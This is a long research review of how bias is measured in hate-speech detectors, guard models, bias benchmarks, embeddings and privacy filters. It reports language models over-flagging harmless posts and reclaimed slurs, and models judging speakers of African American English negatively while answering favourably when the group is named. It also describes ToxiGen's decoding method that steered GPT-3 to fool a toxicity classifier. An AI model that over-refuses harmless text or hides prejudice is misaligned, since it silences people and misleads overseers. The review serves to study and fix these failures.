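Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built the test sentences for *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* from real tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, whereas HateCheck's writers made up their own sentences. Gender-queer is the paper's umbrella term for people whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people. Dorn's team turned 109 tweets that used slurs without apparent hostility into templates, then inserted eight different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each version would be harmful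 if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not.

The author's identity changed most of the answers. The annotators rated 15.5% of the texts harmful when the author was an insider and 82.4% when the author was an outsider. They agreed on 83% of their judgements about insiders. The labellers in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* agreed far less, perhaps because they did not have the explicit definition of harm that these annotators had.

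Dorn's team tested Perspective API, Detoxify (an open toxicity classifier) and three language models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. All five did worst on the 464 texts whose wording showed that the speaker was an insider, for instance by using "us". None scored above 0.24 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. With the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 93% of the harmful texts, but only 5% of its flags were correct.

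F1 is a poor guide to false positives because so few of these texts were harmful. The published recall figures are consistent with a total of 15 harmful texts. If that total is right, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts and Perspective API about 18%. Mistral had the highest F1 score, 0.24, in a run that wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless texts but missed two-thirds of the harmful ones. The models' false positive rates therefore differed much more than their uniformly low F1 scores indicate.

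The researchers selected tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so Detoxify was bound to do badly, and classifiers trained on similar data probably were too. The experiment shows that these systems misclassify such tweets, but not how often they misclassify tweets by gender-queer people in general.

A shared task, in which many teams compete on the same data, has since tested how well systems recognize reclaimed slurs in unaltered posts. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, collected 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English that contained terms for LGBTQ+ people. Five native speakers judged whether each post used its term in a reclaimed way, and 19 teams built systems to predict the majority answer. Each score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for reclaimed uses and one for other uses.

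| Language | Best score from the post alone | Annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Posts judged reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.90 | 0.60 | 346 of 1,811 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.30 | 221 of 1,461 |
| English | 0.64 | 0.16 | 147 of 1,711 |

The systems did best where people agreed most. Because people agreed so little on the English posts, much of the apparent error may be in the majority labels. The 0.64 therefore does not show that the systems were worse at classifying English posts.

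The high Italian score also has a simpler explanation, since a system could do well by memorising particular words. Scrambled spellings of one anti-gay slur appeared 61 times in the test data, always in reclaimed use, while "trans" appeared in 451 posts judged not reclaimed and only five judged reclaimed. The organisers had also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which gave systems another shortcut.

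For Italian and Spanish, teams could also use the author's profile. Adding it lowered scores in 15 of the 24 entries that allow a comparison and never raised them by more than about 0.03, which was unexpected given how much identity mattered to Dorn's annotators. One team suspected that profiles often added only generic text, such as a home city or a taste in music, and another found that they diluted the signs of reclaimed use in the posts.

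### Hostility without hostile words

The best-known source of real examples of implicit hate is *Latent Hatred*, by ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021). According to *When to Invoke* (2026), which uses it as a test, the collection has 22,056 tweets from accounts of American extremist groups, including 6,346 with implicit hate. Each implicitly hateful tweet comes with a plain statement of what it implies. Such tweets may depend on irony, coded terms or knowledge of current events, and *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes them as still far harder to detect than explicit hate.

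In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They gave it sample sentences about one group, either harmless or subtly toxic, and had it write more of the same kind. Of these statements, 98.2% contained no slurs or swearing.

For about 14,000 of these, the researchers made GPT-3 work against a toxicity classifier called HateBERT. At each step they chose the next word by a weighted sum:

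score = ½ log(probability of the word according to GPT-3) + ½ log(probability of the desired verdict according to HateBERT)

After toxic samples, the method favoured fluent sentences that HateBERT would wrongly rate as harmless, and after harmless samples it favoured those that HateBERT would wrongly rate as toxic. In a comparison of 250 statements, HateBERT misclassified sentences produced by this method 26.4% of the time, against 16.8% for ordinary generation.

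Each statement takes its label from the samples used to prompt GPT-3, so the labels are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. Human raters agreed with the toxic label for 67.7% of ordinary statements but only 40.3% of those generated to fool the HateBERT classifier. Steering GPT-3 to fool the classifier often made the text less toxic, so some of the classifier's apparent misses were correct decisions.

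Training HateBERT on *ToxiGen* also showed that a detector's gains on constructed text can greatly overstate its gains on human-written text. Before this training, HateBERT scored a toxic *ToxiGen* statement above a harmless one 57% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards it did so 96% of the time on statements that people had checked. On the human-written tweets of *Latent Hatred*, the figure rose only from 60% to 67%.

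Later detectors had the same weakness. *ImpScore* (2024) introduced a score for how indirectly a sentence expresses its meaning, and found that GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's moderation tool were all worse at detecting hate as sentences became more indirect. *ToxiGen* was one of its three test sets, so some of the drop on that set may come from subtle statements that were never toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors.

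### Harmless text that language models flag

Language models can also flag too much when they look for implicit hate. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral on *Latent Hatred*, *ToxiGen* and a third collection of social media posts. GPT-3.5 was fairly balanced, but LLaMA 2 and Mixtral often marked harmless posts as hateful when they mentioned a minority group together with a sensitive subject. One example was a news headline about vandals who had targeted the home of Black women.

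This tendency appeared in the two collections of real posts but hardly at all on *ToxiGen*. Zhang and colleagues explain that *ToxiGen*'s harmless statements tend to mention a group or a sensitive subject, but not both. Constructed tests can reveal only the errors that their sentences can trigger, and *ToxiGen* was not designed to include news about crimes against minorities.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that offensive words explain only part of such over-flagging. About half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. GPT-3.5 also flagged a comment without one, "Yes you are." Comments without offensive terms outnumbered comments with them by more than three to one in every dataset, so each was still less likely to be wrongly flagged.

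To look for other causes, the researchers asked models to imagine who had written a comment and in what situation. The imagined scenes featured politics, debate and conspiracy theories more for wrongly flagged comments than for comments the models had passed. These scenes may not reveal how the models made their decisions. As a separate check, the researchers added short topic cues before comments, which changed the false positive rate.

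Among the eleven models tested, larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless comments than smaller ones of the same type. However, GPT-4 Turbo's remaining mistakes were more strongly linked to particular topics than those of the two weaker models the team examined.

### Eleven languages

Most tests so far are in English. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues compared both kinds of error in eleven languages, using HateCheck and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages. The multilingual set leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalent, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about reclaimed slurs outside English.

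The five open systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard). The researchers measured how often each system scored implicit hate above harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as negations and criticism that quotes abuse. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences, averaging their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences. Guessing would score 0.5 on both measures. The keyword list gives no score, so its row shows accuracy instead.

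| System | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system performed reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. HateCheck includes only English sentences on which annotators agreed, so the standard in English is unusually high. Without English, the systems still performed reliably worse in 46 of 50 combinations.

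The more capable guard models improved greatly in nine languages but barely at all in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard. Three models and two lagging languages are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that average performance can rise while some languages barely improve.

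When a detector is tested in many languages, its best and worst results will differ somewhat by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, a test with 100 sentences in each would show an average gap of 9.2 points. The rate at which the large Qwen3Guard model missed implicit hate differed by 68.6 points between English and Hindi, far more than the 23.5 points expected by chance. The rate at which it flagged harmless sentences differed by 11.2 points across languages, which was no more than expected by chance.

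The Hindi results also show why an audit needs to measure both false positives and missed hate. The large Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 19.9% of harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate in any language, but missed 77.1% of implicit hate in Hindi, its highest rate in any language. An auditor who counted only false positives would conclude that the model treated Hindi speakers best.

The paper argues that detectors should judge what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of how it is worded. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops detectors of this kind, and Sabadin and Harding are executives there. The researchers state that they have not tested this alternative and know of no public test sets suited to testing it on grooming, coercion or scams. The poor results of existing systems do not show that this kind of detector would do better. The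 measurements of existing systems are easier to trust, because the researchers released their code and outputs.

### Guard models and written policies

Guard models are better than older classifiers at recognising implicit hate, but they can still flag a lot of harmless text. On the English sentences, PolyGuard missed 0.7% of implicit hate but flagged 60.7% of the harmless sentences. The large Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% and flagged 26.2%. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs.

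All three ran under their built-in safety policies, which their makers designed for judging requests to a chatbot. These results therefore do not show how a guard model would perform under a policy that explicitly allowed reclaimed slurs and criticism that quotes hate speech.

Dorn's experiment gives some indirect evidence. Every prompt to the three language models included the annotators' written definition of harm, under which whether most uses of slurs are harmful depends on who is speaking. With the definition alone, LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless texts by evident insiders, again assuming 15 harmful ones. Stating that the author was an insider made no clear difference. Adding four worked examples with explanations cut the rate to about 15%, but the share of harmful texts caught also fell, from 87% to 73%. For GPT-3.5, stating that the author was an insider reduced false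 positives from about 60% to 35%.

A written policy alone was not enough for these three models, but examples made a large difference to one of them. All three are now old, and current models follow instructions much better. A policy will probably help most when the sentence alone is enough to judge whether it is toxic, as in "No [group] deserves to die". It can help less with a slur on a page that does not show who wrote it.

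### From test sentences to ordinary text

Error rates on constructed sentences do not show how much ordinary text a filter would remove. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 60% of harmless pages that contain a reclaimed slur and 1% of other harmless pages. If one harmless page in a thousand contains such a slur, the detector flags 1.06% of harmless pages overall, which makes the problem hard to notice. On a forum where a fifth of harmless pages contain such a slur, it flags 12.8%. Tests on constructed sentences can estimate the 60% rate, but only a survey of real pages can show how common the slurs are and where they appear.

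Constructed sentences are also much shorter than most web pages. Those in HateCheck average about nine words. A long page gives a detector more context, which may correct a mistake, but also more words that could trigger one. Some detectors may classify the same page differently depending on whether a developer scores it whole or sentence by sentence.

A test built from templates has fewer independent examples than sentences. Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 implicit-hate sentences in each language, but these came from only about 20 templates. A detector that misclassifies one sentence is likely to misclassify the others from the same template. The gap expected by chance was therefore about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent sentences.

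Requiring clear labels also limits what the tests cover. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. None of its 29 tests compares the same message in two dialects, so a detector could pass them all and still misread "She be killing it every damn time". Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness.

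*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by some of the team behind the Wikipedia templates, introduced a large set of real online comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identity. Real comments bring back the labelling errors that templates avoid, so each kind of test can catch mistakes the other misses. Newly written sentences have an advantage over both because a model can't have been trained on them. HateCheck, for example, has been public since 2021, so its sentences and their correct labels may be in a recent model's training data.

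## Whether measures of bias agree with each other and with behaviour

In the tests above, a detector is biased if it makes more mistakes on one group's language than on another's. Researchers also use "bias" for the tone in which a corpus mentions a group, the word associations a model has learned, and a model's decisions about people. If measures of these all reflect one construct, a model that does badly on one measure should tend to do badly on the others. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, such agreement is evidence of convergent validity, and a measure that predicts how a model treats people has predictive validity.

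### A corpus score based on sentiment

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, turned the requirements of the EU's AI Act into tests for language models. The Act tells developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The COMPL-AI test for this starts with a list of terms for sensitive groups, such as "black", "female" and "Jew". A program rates the sentiment of the text within a fixed distance of each term. The test then calculates how unequally positive sentiment is spread across the groups, using the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists apply to incomes. Its usual formula is

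G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where xᵢ is the positive sentiment near terms for group i, n is the number of groups and x̄ is their average. If two groups have values of 0.3 and 0.1, G is 0.25. If all groups have the same value, G is zero.

On 2,000 random samples from the Pile, the score was 0.455. If there were only two groups, this would mean that one had about 21 times as much positive sentiment as the other. With 20 groups, the score would be nearly the same if nine had no positive sentiment and the other eleven had equal amounts. In a small sample, some groups may have none simply because few texts mention them.

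The score also does not show which group is treated better, since swapping two groups' values leaves it unchanged. It counts only positive sentiment, so a group mentioned neutrally and a group mentioned with hatred could both have values near zero. A developer could improve the score by deleting positive text about the better-treated group. In the example with two groups, lowering 0.3 to 0.1 brings G to zero without changing any text about the other group.

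Sentiment near a group's name is also a poor proxy for the writer's attitude to the group. "The street was lovely before the Muslims moved in" contains a positive word and no negative ones, while a sympathetic report on an attack on a mosque contains many negative ones. The test would skip the forum remark about "those families" because it contains no listed term. It would also skip most harmless posts in AAE, because it scores text about groups rather than text by their members. A filter could remove every AAE post that names no group and leave the score unchanged. A larger sample would fix the problem of rare mentions but not these failures of content validity.

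Guldimann and colleagues had no access to the training data of any of the 12 models they studied, so they could not run the test on it. They also test the trained models because, they acknowledge, some biases may not be detectable in a dataset alone.

### Four results for the same models

COMPL-AI includes three tests of bias in models. RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a harmful statement that differ only in the group they name. BBQ uses questions that invite prejudice, such as which of two men fleeing an explosion planted the bomb. The text gives no evidence, so the right answer is "Unknown". BOLD has the model complete openings from Wikipedia articles, then compares the toxicity, sentiment and gendered wording of the completions across groups.

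A separate fairness score averages two tests closer to real use. One checks whether a person's sex affects the model's guess about their income, and the other checks whether the model makes similar recommendations to people with different characteristics. The table shows the nine models with results on every test. Higher scores are better.

| Model | RedditBias | BBQ | BOLD | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
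| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Yi-34B | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Across these models, RedditBias correlates at −0.40 with BBQ and 0.40 with BOLD, and BBQ correlates at −0.39 with BOLD. Nine models are too few to distinguish any of these figures from zero, and the BBQ scores vary too little to correlate much with anything. Still, three good measures of the same construct ought to agree more closely. Qwen1.5-72B has the best average on the three bias tests but the worst fairness score, while Llama 2-70B has the second-worst average and the best fairness score.

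COMPL-AI averages the three bias tests into a single score, which hides the disagreement between them. Llama 2-7B did very well on BBQ and badly on RedditBias, and its average is 0.65. The tests may disagree because some are faulty, or because they measure different things that researchers all call bias.

### What researchers meant by "bias"

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and gives good evidence that researchers use the term "racial bias" loosely. Some papers used it for typically African American names lying closer to unpleasant words in a model. Others used it for sentiment programs that rated sentences differently depending on the names in them, or for toxicity detectors that scored African American English as more offensive. The first two problems concern text about Black people and the third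 concerns text by them, so a developer could fix one without fixing the others.

The review also compared the reasons each paper gave for its work with what the paper measured. Thirty papers cited allocational harm, which occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans or other resources unfairly. Only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers instead measured stereotypes in a model and assumed that these would later affect decisions such as screening job applications. Twenty-three gave vague reasons or none, and about a third showed no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias only as a cause of poor performance.

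Blodgett and other colleagues then examined stereotype benchmarks in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). These usually contain pairs of sentences that should differ only in the group they mention. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) reports that the faults in widely used benchmarks include typing errors, missing words, pairs that differ in several ways at once, and comparisons between groups that are not comparable.

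Suppose a test compares "The Ghanaian man was poor" with "The tall woman was poor". If a model rates the first sentence as more likely, the cause could be nationality, sex, height or how common the words are. Nobody can say what a total over thousands of such pairs measures, even if it looks precise.

### Word associations and later behaviour

More than a third of the papers in the 2020 review studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The standard bias measure for them is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close a word w is to two sets of words, A and B:

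s(w, A, B) = average similarity to A − average similarity to B

If A contains career words and B contains family words, a positive result means w is closer to the career words. The test adds up the results for a set of male words, subtracts the total for a set of female words and divides by the standard deviation. A large positive score means the embeddings associate men with careers and women with families.

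In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether this score predicts how a finished system behaves. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, then made them more or less biased, either by changing the mix of sentences in the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. With each version, they trained systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to and to detect hate speech, and compared the systems' accuracy across groups.

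No relation between the bias measures held across all conditions. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in the pronoun task with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. English hate speech detection showed no relation in the overall data. For the share of hateful tweets that the detector caught, moving the word vectors produced a moderate positive correlation and changing the training text produced a moderate negative one, so the two cancelled out. Spanish hate speech detection showed no overall positive correlation for bias concerning either gender or migrants.

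Even before the embeddings were adjusted, the two methods gave opposite results. With fastText, the English detector's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech against men than against women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. A developer could therefore reverse this bias by switching methods, without changing the data.

Another problem was that the existing Spanish translation of the test partly measured grammar. Spanish embeddings group words by grammatical gender, and almost all the test's abstract nouns for science and for art, such as *ciencia* and *novela*, were feminine. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

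Their evidence covers simple embeddings that today's chatbots have replaced, and tasks that classify text rather than generate it. The comparison could also be unfair to WEAT, because a score for career and family words has no obvious connection with insults. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) addresses this objection by matching what the two kinds of measure cover. It describes earlier work in which Cao and colleagues chose toxic and non-toxic words from Jigsaw's comments, then tested associations with them. The pronoun task supports the objection, because its test sentences use common career words, as WEAT does. But a measure that predicts behaviour only when both use the same vocabulary is of limited help to developers, who can't foresee every use of a model.

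### Bias relative to what

Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, blame part of the confusion on a missing reference point. They define social bias as the distance between the associations in a text or model and the associations that someone has chosen as unbiased. For two groups, their measure is

bias = |p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are each group's share of the associations found and r₁ and r₂ are the reference shares. To apply it to a corpus, a program finds three-sentence passages that mention a concept, such as "scientist", and counts those with words for only one of the groups.

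Suppose 30 passages about scientists mention only men and 10 mention only women, so the shares are 75% and 25%. Measured against an even split, the bias is 0.5. If 70% of scientists in some country are men and the developer uses that as the reference, the bias is only 0.1. Both answers are correct, but a developer who reports one has to say which reference it used. COMPL-AI uses an even split for its corpus score without discussing the choice.

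Bommasani and Liang tested their measures against most aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. For convergent validity, they checked that automatic counts agreed with human judgements. They did not make the usual comparison with earlier measures because they considered none trustworthy enough. For predictive validity, they compared gender and ethnic bias in word embeddings with American employment figures for 104 occupations. Their measure correlated with the figures in every setting, while some earlier measures had no correlation or a strongly negative one.

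One of the failures occurred because an earlier measure added the similarity of "scientist" to "man" and its similarity to "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other. It therefore gave a high bias score to a word equally close to both.

They also re-examined eight methods for removing bias from embeddings. Each had reduced bias on the measure its developers used, but seven increased it on the new measure. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a method appears to work. This does not prove that the seven methods made any system treat people worse, because employment figures show only that the new measure reflects society, not that it predicts harm.

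The same problem affects claims about training data. Bommasani and Liang found that the internal representations of the language model GPT-2 had more gender bias than its training text, while 250,000 texts written by the model had slightly less. Whether training appears to have amplified the bias in the data therefore depends on whether one measures the model's representations or its writing.

### Judging speakers by dialect

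The measures described so far all depend on words that name a group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, avoided those words by adapting the matched guise, a method from linguistics in which listeners judge recordings of people speaking different languages or dialects. The researchers gave texts in AAE or standard American English to 12 versions of five language models and asked the models about the person who had written each text. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its standard version had "I am". The results were similar whether the two texts had the same meaning or were different tweets, a comparison that is less controlled but closer to real use.

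To see which traits the models associated with AAE, the team used adjectives from a series of studies of American racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three adjectives were also among the top five that people gave for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. On average, the models' associations were more negative than people's in any of the studies.

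When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback, every leading stereotype was positive when the prompt named the group and negative when it only showed text in African American English. They conclude that this training hid the prejudice without removing it.

The team also asked the models to match speakers with 84 occupations. A negative score means that an occupation had a weaker link with AAE than with standard English. The average score was −0.046, clearly below zero, with a standard deviation of 0.053. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the occupations were still linked more with AAE. These included cook, soldier, guard and several jobs in entertainment. The occupations with the weakest links to AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist,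 all require a degree.

In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were more likely to suggest convicting speakers of AAE. They also chose the death penalty for first-degree murder significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE.

A general bias against non-standard writing does not adequately explain these results. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with random errors, but neither accounted for the stereotypes. Each of the eight AAE features they tested separately produced stereotypes, including the habitual "be" in "She be killing it every damn time". Texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes.

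The scenarios give a model almost no information except dialect, whereas a recruiter's software would also have a CV and a court would have evidence. They may therefore overstate how much dialect would change a real decision. The models are also old, but in Törnberg's partial replication with more recent models, dialect again mattered far more than names. The original result is therefore unlikely to be specific to early models, although the replication doesn't show how models released since then behave.

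### Implicit associations and decisions

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Bai and colleagues, found a similar gap without using dialect. GPT-4 showed no bias on three leading benchmarks, but it showed stereotyped associations on an adapted version of the Implicit Association Test. Psychologists use the original test to infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words. Language models have no comparable reaction time, so the adapted version uses prompts that draw out associations between groups and words. The researchers stress that "implicit bias" here describes a pattern of answers and does not imply that models have minds like people's.

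According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), scores on this test correlate strongly with embedding-based measures and predict the model's decisions. Prediction is easier when the second test closely resembles the first, which may explain why this seems to contradict Goldfarb-Tarrant's results. Bai's decision test has the same model choose between people from the groups whose associations were just measured, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant's team measured embeddings and then trained a new system on them for another task.

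A later clinical study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, used the same kind of decision test. In one example, GPT-4o had to say which of two patients, John (white) or Marcus (Black), was more likely to follow medical advice. It had no information about how either had behaved, and it chose John. Across 11,294 decisions by several models, 66.4% followed the discriminatory pattern, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The study also reports this result as an average score of 0.33, counting each stereotyped choice as 1 and each opposite choice as −1, so random choices would average zero.

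The researchers found less bias in decisions than in associations, and suggest that safety training and more varied answers may explain the difference. The design also requires the model to give one patient the good trait and the other the bad one, so it cannot answer that both are equally likely to follow advice. The 66.4% therefore measures which way models lean when they must choose, not how often they would treat a real patient worse.

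Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, sort the growing number of implicit bias tests into word association, text generation and decision-making. They note that research on reducing implicit bias is still limited. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* cites evidence that training against explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged.

### Defining unfairness before measuring it

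Better definitions would at least show which of these results concern the same thing. Truong and colleagues propose that anyone measuring unfairness first specify three elements: the benefit or harm at stake, the "morally arbitrary" factors that should not affect it, and the "morally decisive" factors that may. A system h is then fair if

F^h(b | s, d) = F^h(b | s′, d)

where F^h is the distribution of the benefit or harm b, s and s′ are any two values of the arbitrary factors, and d is the decisive one. In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same chances.

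For a toxicity filter, the harm could be the removal of a page, the arbitrary factor could be the writer's dialect, and the decisive factor could be whether the page is toxic. The rule then requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across dialects. If a developer instead treats standard grammar as decisive, a quality filter that removes most AAE can satisfy the same rule. Truong and colleagues accept that their framework does not settle disputes over which factors should be decisive. Its advantage is that the developer has to state that standard grammar is being treated as decisive, so other people can object.

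The review by Blodgett and colleagues had similarly recommended that researchers say which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. It also argued that representational harm deserves attention for its own sake. Such harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. A chatbot that describes AAE speakers as stupid harms them in this way even if it is never used to assess job applications.

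### What practitioners say

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose work includes testing language-model systems for representational harms. All 12 had run into problems that kept them from using public tests, and no more than two of them used any one test. Five said they could not use any public test because none was useful enough for their purposes.

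Their complaints matched the faults that researchers had found. Several said that the tests lacked a definition of what they measured. One had examined a Jigsaw dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained gendered words. Others found mislabelled examples and lost confidence in the whole test. Half were uncomfortable using public datasets at all, because a model might have been trained on the answers.

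Some obstacles had little to do with validity. Employers worried about security and data licences, gave staff no time to look for existing tests, or offered few rewards for this work. Several practitioners gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to fix. That is understandable when staff are limited, but it means they collect the least data on the hardest problems.

The 12 interviewees are probably not typical. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 other people and interviewed only one of them. People who had struggled with public tests may have been more eager to talk. The interviews show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

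One participant described getting a number from a test and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" The same question applies to the COMPL-AI score of 0.455. Harvey and colleagues recommend that test designers publish the range of scores for known datasets and explain what a 0.3 means compared with a 0.8. They also advise building tests from separate parts, so that a company can replace the list of groups or the example sentences, and rechecking validity after every change.

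The practitioners had similar difficulties with other abstract or disputed concepts, such as disinformation, but not with things that anyone can observe directly, such as whether a system's output contains a phone number.

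## Tests of detectors for private information

Anyone can see whether a text contains a phone number, but not whether the number is private. On the forum page, Denise Carter gives her mobile number to neighbours who may want to help with a street party. Few people would object to that, but most would object if a chatbot gave the same number to a stranger who asked about her.

### Two ideas of privacy

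Most masking software protects privacy by searching for listed types of identifiers, such as names, addresses and account numbers. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends instead on whether the flow of information between people follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information.

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) apply this theory to training data. A flow has five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. When a developer trains a model on Denise Carter's post, the type of information stays the same, but the number now goes to people other than her neighbours, for purposes beyond organising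 a party.

Searching for names and numbers can miss private information and flag public information. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob replies with a question about custody of her children. His question reveals the divorce but contains no name or number. A company's phone number has the same format as a private one, but nobody needs to hide it.

Sometimes no amount of masking is enough to protect privacy. A person in crisis who texts a helpline expects the counsellor to keep the conversation confidential, even with the name removed. Brown and colleagues note that Crisis Text Line, a prominent helpline, admitted sharing such data to help a company train customer-service models.

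They conclude that masking is useful only for details that have a fixed form and are private in any context, and that developers should train language models on text explicitly intended for the public. That rule would protect more people than masking, but web pages seldom state their intended audience, so a developer would need another proxy to apply it. Contextual integrity defines privacy more clearly than a list does, but it is much harder to turn into what Jacobs and Wallach call an instrument, so the available tests of detectors use lists.

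### Whose names the tools miss

A false negative in a privacy filter leaves someone's private details in the corpus, unlike a false positive in a toxicity filter, which deletes someone's writing. If the privacy filter misses some groups' names more often than others', the error is differential and those groups get less protection.

Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested three tools: Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's Data Loss Prevention service, and Microsoft's open-source Presidio. They took 32 templates from real customer-service chats, such as "this was from [name]", and filled them with names from American mortgage applications, New York City birth records and the membership of Congress. For the first two sources, they linked a name to a racial or ethnic group if more than 75% of the people with that name were recorded as members of the group. The table shows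 the share of names that each tool missed.

| Source of names | Group | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, set 1 | Black | 20.0% | 18.1% | 29.5% |
| Mortgages, set 1 | White | 21.3% | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| Mortgages, set 2 | Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Mortgages, set 2 | White | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| New York births | Asian and Pacific Islander | 21.3% | 43.6% | 22.0% |
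| New York births | Black | 28.9% | 56.3% | 32.6% |
| New York births | White | 26.9% | 29.2% | 25.9% |
| Congress (full names) | Asian and Pacific Islander | 23.0% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Congress (full names) | White and other | 12.1% | 6.7% | 7.7% |

The largest gap was in the second mortgage set, where Google's tool missed 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 18.6% of White ones. The researchers had matched the two groups for how common their names are in the United States, so rarity does not explain the gap. Presidio's gap on the same names was 3.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. On the New York names, Amazon's tool and Presidio both missed Asian and Pacific Islander names less often than White ones.

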